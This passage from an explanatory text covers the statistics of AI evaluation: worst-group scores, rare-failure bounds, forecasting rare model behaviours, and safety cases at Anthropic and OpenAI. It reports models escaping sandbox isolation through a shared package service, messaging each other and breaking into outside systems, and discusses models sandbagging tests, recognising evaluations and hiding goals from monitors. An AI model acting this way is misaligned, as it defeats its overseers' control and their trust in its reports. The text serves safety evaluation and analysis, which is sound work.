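The worst groups gained between 12 and 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by between one and four. Stopping training early didn't help by itself. When the bird network trained on average loss and stopped early, it was right 93.8% of the time on average but only 6.7% of the time on its worst group. All these networks are tiny by today's standards, so the figures aren't a guide to how much average accuracy a current language model would lose for the same gain in its worst group.

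The method works only for groups that someone has named in advance and labelled in the training data. A group with unreliable labels can also distort the result. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the learner then either fits the errors in that group's labels or never reduces the group's loss to the level of the other groups.

### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

Luck tends to lower a worst-group score, because every group's measured score is partly luck and the lowest of many scores usually belongs to an unlucky group. The table shows the average lowest score for a system whose true accuracy is 90% in every group.

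| Number of groups | 50 questions per group | 1,000 questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 20 | 81% | 88% |
| 100 | 78% | 88% |

With twenty languages and 50 questions in each, the road-building firm should expect a worst-group score of about 81% even if the assistant serves every language equally well. The firm might then spend months improving the assistant in a language where it has no particular problem. Adding small groups to a benchmark also tends to lower the worst-group score for the same system.

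The simplest remedy is to test the lowest-scoring groups again with new questions. The second score will usually be close to 90% if the first was bad luck, and low again if the assistant really is bad at Polish.

### Someone who searches for a failure

Suppose one in every 10,000 messages that an attacker might think of makes the assistant reveal the firm's prices. If the firm tests 1,000 such messages at random, it has a 90% chance of seeing no leak. An attacker who tries messages at random has an even chance of success after about 6,900 attempts and a 99% chance after about 46,000. A computer program can send that many automatically.

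Real attackers do better than random because they can change a message that nearly worked and try again, then reuse and share any message that works. For the attacker this is a strong-link case, since one success is enough and thousands of failed attempts don't matter. An average over fixed test prompts weights every prompt equally, so it describes a user who picks prompts from that list at random. The average is even less informative if the list is published, because a developer can then fix the model's response to each prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

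Even a crude search finds many more failures than random testing. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing which benchmark tasks to run on an AI agent when running all of them would cost too much. They chose 100 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified for an agent running GPT-5.2 Codex. The agent failed 27.4% of tasks chosen at random, but 53.0% of those that another AI model had picked as difficult from their descriptions alone.

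Another method, which chose tasks from many categories, estimated the agent's overall success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. No method was best at both finding failures and estimating the average. Asgari and colleagues looked for difficult tasks, not hostile ones, and the model that selected the tasks never saw the agent's work. An attacker who can see every reply from the agent has a considerable advantage over that model.

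Reporting the worst result over all possible messages would give every system the same verdict, because there is probably some text that makes any large language model produce a bad answer. Testers can learn more by limiting the attackers, for example to 40 hours of work and no access to the model's internals, and reporting how many succeed and how long they take. The result still doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, because attackers can find failures too rare to occur in normal use and miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of input.

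### How often and how bad

For ordinary users, the firm needs to know both how often the assistant fails and how much harm each failure does. If the assistant gives the wrong office opening hours once a day and wrong information about a bridge closure once a year, an error count will make the opening hours look like the main problem.

When losses can be measured in money, a common way to combine frequency and severity is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases. To calculate it from N cases, an evaluator sorts the losses from largest to smallest, takes the worst share α, and averages them:

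CVaR_α = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_αN) / αN,

where L₁ is the largest loss and αN is the number of cases in the worst share.

Suppose two systems pay the firm's suppliers. System E makes a £100 mistake on 10% of invoices, and System F makes a £10,000 mistake on 0.1% of them. The mean loss is £10 per invoice for both.

| Invoices included | Mean loss, System E | Mean loss, System F |
|---|---|---|
| All | £10 | £10 |
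| Worst 10% | £100 | £100 |
| Worst 5% | £100 | £200 |
| Worst 1% | £100 | £1,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | £100 | £10,000 |

System F's result for the worst 5% is £200 because only a fiftieth of those invoices contain a mistake, and £10,000 divided by 50 is £200. The share α sets how far the measure moves from the mean towards the single worst case. (Worst-at-k does something similar for repeated answers to one prompt.)

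Whether System F is worse depends on who bears the loss. A company that pays 100,000 invoices a month would lose about £1 million with either system and has little reason to consider more than the average loss. A small firm that pays 50 invoices a month would lose about £500 in a typical month with System E. With System F it would usually lose nothing, but one mistake could leave it unable to pay its staff.

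CVaR also needs a test large enough to include the losses that matter. System F has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 1,000 invoices. If that happened, its measured loss would be zero at every share, and it would look far better than System E.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an evaluator can set this chance to 5%:

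(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. The firm therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without dangerous advice to show that the assistant gives it in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

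A failure or two during the test doesn't make the target unreachable, but it makes the test longer.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which is twice as good as the firm requires, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, its chance is 74%.

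The trials also have to be independent, and someone has to notice the failures. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 answers, but they are weak evidence about questions outside the 300. If the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If the model changes, the old trials count only as far as the developer can argue that the new version behaves like the old one.

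These limits matter most for systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of such software because they would require far too much testing. The aviation target, for example, is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

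Butler and Finelli found that models of how reliability grows as developers fix bugs don't remove the need for excessive testing. They also examined software that uses separately written versions as backups, an approach that assumes the versions fail independently. Testing that assumption directly would mean measuring how often two versions fail together, which is even rarer than one version failing.

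Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the software in the most critical roles may be good enough, but that its makers often cannot show that it is.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to compare their rates with these at 95% confidence.

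| What the test should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's, if the cars have a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Cars that are 20% safer than people are safer (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first figure for deaths again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

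Their calculation assumes that the only thing known about a car is how far it has driven. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, which give some confidence in it before it drives. It is better to ask how much the miles add to that confidence.

An invented example shows how much prior confidence matters. Suppose a system either has a design flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 trials or almost never fails. If its engineers start with a 50% chance that the flaw exists, 3,000 clean trials reduce that to about 5%. If design and review had already reduced the chance to 10%, the same trials reduce it to about 0.6%. But if the flaw causes a failure only once in 100,000 trials, 3,000 clean trials barely change either estimate. The mailing-list contributor likewise says that strong claims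 remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Driverless taxis have since driven enough miles to measure their injury rate, which looked impractical in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

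The second figure corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound is 7.75, which is still 87% below 58, so chance can't explain the difference.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar pattern. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because companies also have to report trivial ones. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

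There is much less evidence for individual cities. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in three places, and its website shows a 100% reduction for each.

| Place | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
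| Atlanta area | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but this "100%" record is strong evidence in Los Angeles and weak evidence in Atlanta. In Los Angeles, it shows that the cars have a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, it doesn't show that they are better at all, because human drivers would have a 15% chance of driving the same distance without a serious crash.

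Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would only just reach the 95% confidence level. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

However, Waymo may not need 11 billion miles, because that figure is for cars that are only 20% safer than people. If its cars have 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer, though not by how much. Quartz (2026) reported in March that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles, so the fleet added at most about 50 million more in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. This date is rough, because the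 national death rate includes rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

None of these figures covers conditions the fleet hasn't driven in. The cities have little snow, and the cars use roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The totals also combine many versions of the software. If a faulty update made every car misread the same road sign, hundreds could crash on one day. Miles driven by earlier versions don't rule that out, and the usual calculation of uncertainty doesn't account for it because it treats crashes as independent. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready, and uses crash data as a check afterwards.

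### Forecasting failures before they happen

Language models handle so many requests that failures too rare to appear in any normal test can happen every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to predict such failures from a test with far fewer requests.

The method first estimates the chance that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so researchers sample thousands of answers to the same prompt or, where they can, read the probabilities the model gives to each possible word. Two prompts that both produced a refusal might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and only the first is a serious concern.

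The next step is to see how the most dangerous prompts change as the sample grows. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the forecast continues like this:

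| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The reason to expect such a pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel type, and convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

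ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants and a is negative. This is a straight line, so the researchers can fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n will exceed:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

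Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n prompts once. With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one bad answer can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

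### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training.

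The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This matters because an underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

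The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. But the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02, so in many of the misses the predicted and actual probabilities were probably both tiny.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but less realistic than looking for any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times, and the researchers checked whether its answers contained a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

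Jones and colleagues then tested forecasts of behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases a developer would most need to forecast, where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option. A model's answers to these questions may also not match what it would do in actual use.

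### What breaks the forecasts

The rule of three makes no assumption about how risk varies between prompts. The forecasting method can forecast much rarer failures from the same number of prompts because it assumes that the riskiest prompts follow a regular pattern, but that assumption can fail. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 mentions a particular bridge whose entry in the firm's database is wrong, and the assistant always gives dangerous advice about it. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 98% chance of missing that bridge. The other conversations contain no evidence of the error, so the forecast may be reassuring. In 100,000 real conversations, though, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 86%.

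The fitted line also depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change its slope. The forecasts covered samples at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they didn't test this because billions of prompts would have cost too much.

The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones. This assumption fails when an attacker adjusts each message based on the model's replies, or when new users bring new kinds of work. Developers can reduce the second problem by drawing test prompts from recent real conversations and updating the forecast as more arrive. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a live system this way, which would also show whether the riskiest prompts are becoming more dangerous.

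If a model recognises tests, the forecast can be wrong even when the prompts are representative. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations when it detects signs of a test, but once in 10,000 when it doesn't. The elicitation probabilities then describe only its behaviour under test, and the fitted line extrapolates that behaviour to more tests. Running more prompts makes the forecast more precise but doesn't correct the error. The rule of three has the same problem, because 30,000 clean trials would bound only the failure rate under test.

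Replaying real conversations may help, since they contain fewer of the artificial details that reveal a test. But the replay has to reproduce everything else the model would encounter in use, including working tools and believable records. Comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in a sample of live conversations is a more direct check. For very rare failures, however, the live sample would have to be as large as the one the forecast was meant to avoid.

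## Safety cases: arguments in which every necessary claim must hold

Tests alone usually can't show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, so the makers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants combine them with other evidence, such as design analysis and inspections. A safety case joins this evidence into one argument. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Like the council bid, a safety case can fail because one part is missing.

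### How a safety case is built

A safety case has a top claim, such as "the train is safe", and sub-claims that together imply it. The lowest sub-claims rest directly on evidence, such as test reports. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the other parts: arguments, which connect each claim to whatever supports it; side claims, which justify those connections; and defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine any part of the case.

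Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing an AI model won't give criminals significant help breaking into company networks. The case might rest on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the attacks that matter. | Records of past attacks, advice from security experts |
| 2. A model that can't do the test tasks can't help much with those attacks. | Comparisons of the tasks with real attacks |
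| 3. The model failed the test tasks. | Records of the tests |
| 4. The model did as well on the tasks as it could. | Tests with better tools and extra training, checks for deliberate failure |
| 5. Users won't be able to make the model much more capable. | Attempts to do so before release |

The side claim is that if all five claims are true, the release won't give criminals significant help. A benchmark score is direct evidence only for claim 3. If the model failed the tasks on purpose, claim 4 is false, and the low score doesn't show what the model could do for a criminal.

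*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. A developer might also argue that filters will block criminals' requests even if the model is capable of helping. If either argument is enough by itself, the safety case can still hold when the other fails. But the inability argument itself holds only if all five of its claims do.

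### Combining confidence in several claims

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of five claims, and the top claim is true only if all five are. Assume also that the five together are enough to establish it. Confidence in the top claim then has the same limits as the all-pass rate of an output with five required components. It is between 75% and 95%, and about 77% if the claims are independent. In general, if d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about n necessary claims,

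1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ≤ confidence in the top claim ≤ 1 − (the largest d).

If the developer is also only 95% confident in the side claim, it counts as a sixth necessary claim, and the range becomes 70% to 95%.

Averaging confidence across the claims overstates confidence in the top claim. If a developer is 99% confident in four necessary claims and 20% confident in the fifth, the average is 83%, but confidence in the top claim can be at most 20%. The developer could raise the average to 91% by padding the case with five more necessary claims that are uncontroversial and held at 99%, even though adding necessary claims can never make the top claim more likely.

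Multiplying the confidence levels can also be wrong, because claims are often related. The exact rule for two claims is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A is true).

Suppose the evidence for all five claims comes from one laboratory, and the developer is 95% confident in its work. All five claims are true if the laboratory is reliable and false if it isn't. Confidence in the top claim is then 95%, and multiplying would understate it. Multiplying overstates confidence in the top claim when one claim's failure makes another's less likely. For example, an alarm may be too sensitive or not sensitive enough, but not both.

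Shared doubts have the opposite effect on alternative arguments, just as a shared fuel tank made the second pump less useful.

| Structure | Doubts are independent | One doubt affects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Five necessary claims, each held at 95% | 77% | 95% |
| Two alternative arguments, each held at 90% | 99% | 90% |

A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so 77% confidence in a safety case doesn't imply a 23% chance of disaster. But the chance that the argument is wrong can add more risk than the case estimates. Suppose the top claim is that the chance of a disaster this year is one in 10,000, and suppose the chance is one in 100 if that claim is wrong. With 77% confidence in the claim, the overall chance is about 0.24% (0.77 × 0.01% + 0.23 × 1%), or 24 times the claimed figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this general argument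 in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's design put this duct dangerously close to places where fuel could collect.

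BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a bulky safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. The ministry's project team later rated that hazard as tolerable, without an adequate basis. The people involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

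In a safety case like this, every serious hazard needs its own claim that the risk is tolerable, and good work on the others can't make up for a mistake about one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, which reports how many of the identified doubts the developer has resolved. This count can hide a serious problem, because the safety case for an aircraft could score 99 out of 100 even if the remaining doubt is about a fire that would destroy the plane.

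A stricter method, Assurance 2.0, treats a claim as unsupported if there is an unresolved doubt about it or any claim beneath it. Under this rule, the Nimrod's top claim would have remained unsupported while the fire hazard was open. But the rule wouldn't have helped after the project team wrongly rated the hazard as tolerable, because catching that error required someone to check the reasoning. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter cases that the people operating the aircraft could understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer was already known.

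### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced their approach to assurance in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want developers to look actively for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and record how they dealt with each one. In later work, they ask developers to establish that the argument is sound before estimating any probabilities, so a high probability can't make up for a known gap in the argument.

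Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA are more sceptical of attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), they altered the examples that the inventors of twelve methods had used, and found that every method could give implausible results. The inventors had mostly shown that their method gave a sensible answer in one example, and hadn't tested whether it led to better decisions. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

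Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 calculations to part of a published safety case for AI and cyberattacks. The conclusion of this part is that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three sub-claims, with their evidence, and four side claims. The illustrative confidence levels are 60%, 90% and 80% for the sub-claims, with some doubt about the side claims. Multiplying the confidence levels for all seven claims gives about 20% confidence in the conclusion. Adding up the doubts instead gives a lower bound of zero for that confidence.

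To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The full safety case has many more components, so the developer would need even more confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about future attacks.

They also wrongly describe the sum of the doubts as exact when the doubts are independent. The sum is exact only if no two doubts can be true together, while multiplying the confidence in each claim is exact when the claims are independent. The two calculations nearly agree at 99.3% confidence but differ widely at lower confidence.

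Even the individual estimates are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues suggest that language models could act as a panel of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time, especially if its members were trained on similar data. Some doubts may also be impossible to quantify. For example, if the developer relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, someone has to estimate the harm from the attacks it misses, even though nobody can yet describe those attacks.

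According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby also think that reliable absolute figures often can't be obtained in practice. Rough numbers can still help identify where more work would help most. In the seven-day example, removing all doubt about the claim held at 60% would raise the product by two-thirds, compared with only a ninth for the claim held at 90%. Finding the weakest claim requires much less precision than deciding whether the whole case has reached 95%.

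### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) presents an argument with eight main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. If it missed an important one, the evidence for the other claims may not apply.

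The claim about unnoticed misalignment has four lines of support, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given each line alone, but "very unlikely" given all four together. This is reasonable if the lines have different weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model is a fifth as likely as an aligned one to pass a test. Passing reduces the chance of misalignment to about 2%, and passing an independent test of the same strength reduces it to about 0.4%. But if every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, passing the second leaves the chance at about 2%.

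Anthropic itself lists one possible shared weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, that would undermine the direct tests and probably some of the evidence from experience with earlier models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

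The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

In METR's view, then, the argument for safety depends mostly on the claim about limited capabilities. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers are 97% confident that a model can't cause a catastrophe, and 60% confident that safeguards would stop it if it could. If these judgements are independent, reviewers can be 98.8% confident that one or the other will prevent a catastrophe. If the model becomes capable enough to cause one, that confidence falls to 60%, even though the safeguards are no worse, because prevention now depends on them alone. The doubt rises from 1.2% to 40%, about 33 times as much.

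METR's other work suggests that this claim is becoming harder to defend. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Kinniment and colleagues described such capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's general update that month.

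Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. That gap concerned chemical and biological weapons rather than misalignment, but it shows that a claim about safeguards can be false for months without the developer knowing. Someone therefore needs to keep checking a safety case's claims after it is first approved.

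A top claim can also be true when the published case for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. That lack of reports couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

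### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has made a similar move from capability limits to safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability can't be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs adequate safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer justify even training Astra by arguing that it couldn't carry out serious cyberattacks.

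The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how it had introduced safety cases into its process by November. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

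The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises which safeguards OpenAI relies on most at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
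| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation to prevent harm because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone. The claim that isolation would hold failed on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours.

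OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers of the network. The system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That limit doesn't include the time it takes to give the order, so the automatic stop may matter more.

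The incident shows why a safety case should specify what happens when a claim fails. Monitoring worked as a backup for isolation, but the claim that it could detect a problem was much stronger than the separate claim that the problem could be stopped in time. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will now stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standards. This will offer more protection if OpenAI sets those standards clearly before it has a valuable model waiting for approval.

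### Layers of imperfect safeguards

One objection to treating a safety case as a chain of necessary claims is that no single safeguard has to be perfect. It is acceptable for a filter to miss a dangerous request if monitoring catches the model's response. The necessary claim is then that at least one safeguard will stop each dangerous action, which may be much easier to support than a claim that the filter never fails.

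Layering safeguards can greatly reduce risk. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only one action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a shared weakness lets 1% of dangerous actions past all four, about 100 times as many get through. Each safeguard still catches 90% of dangerous actions, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

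Layered safety therefore depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses, and the claim that they do is necessary to the case. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how this claim can fail. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its models were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. They got past both barriers through a single service for managing software packages, using it first to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. They went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

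Alignment and monitoring can also fail together. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, and a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If training gave a model a harmful goal and taught it to keep that goal out of its written reasoning, both safeguards would weaken.

Showing that safeguards fail separately requires trying to defeat them together. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment, which can expose a weakness that several barriers share. A more capable model might still find a weakness that these teams missed, so the safeguards have to be tested again with each new generation of models.

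## Choosing a rule for a release decision

Few release decisions need a full safety case. For the rest, an organisation can often choose a rule by working out what it gains from each success and loses from each failure.

Suppose an online shop is deciding whether to let an AI agent issue refunds. Each request the agent handles correctly saves £1 of staff time. Each failure that nobody catches costs £99 on average, because the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person and someone has to sort it out later.

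### A model of gains and losses

Let p be the agent's success rate, v the value of a success and L the harm from an undetected failure. Without any review, the average gain per task is

pv − (1 − p)L.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even success rate:

p = L / (v + L).

The shop breaks even if the agent gets 99% of requests right. At 97%, the shop would lose £2 per request on average (0.97 − 0.03 × 99). The break-even rate would be 50% if a failure cost only £1, and 99.99% if it cost £9,999.

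Here p is the all-pass rate, not the mean score, which can be much higher.

Now suppose an employee reviews every refund before it goes out, at a cost of r per request, and catches a share d of the failures. If a caught failure does no harm but also saves no time, the average gain is

pv − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − r.

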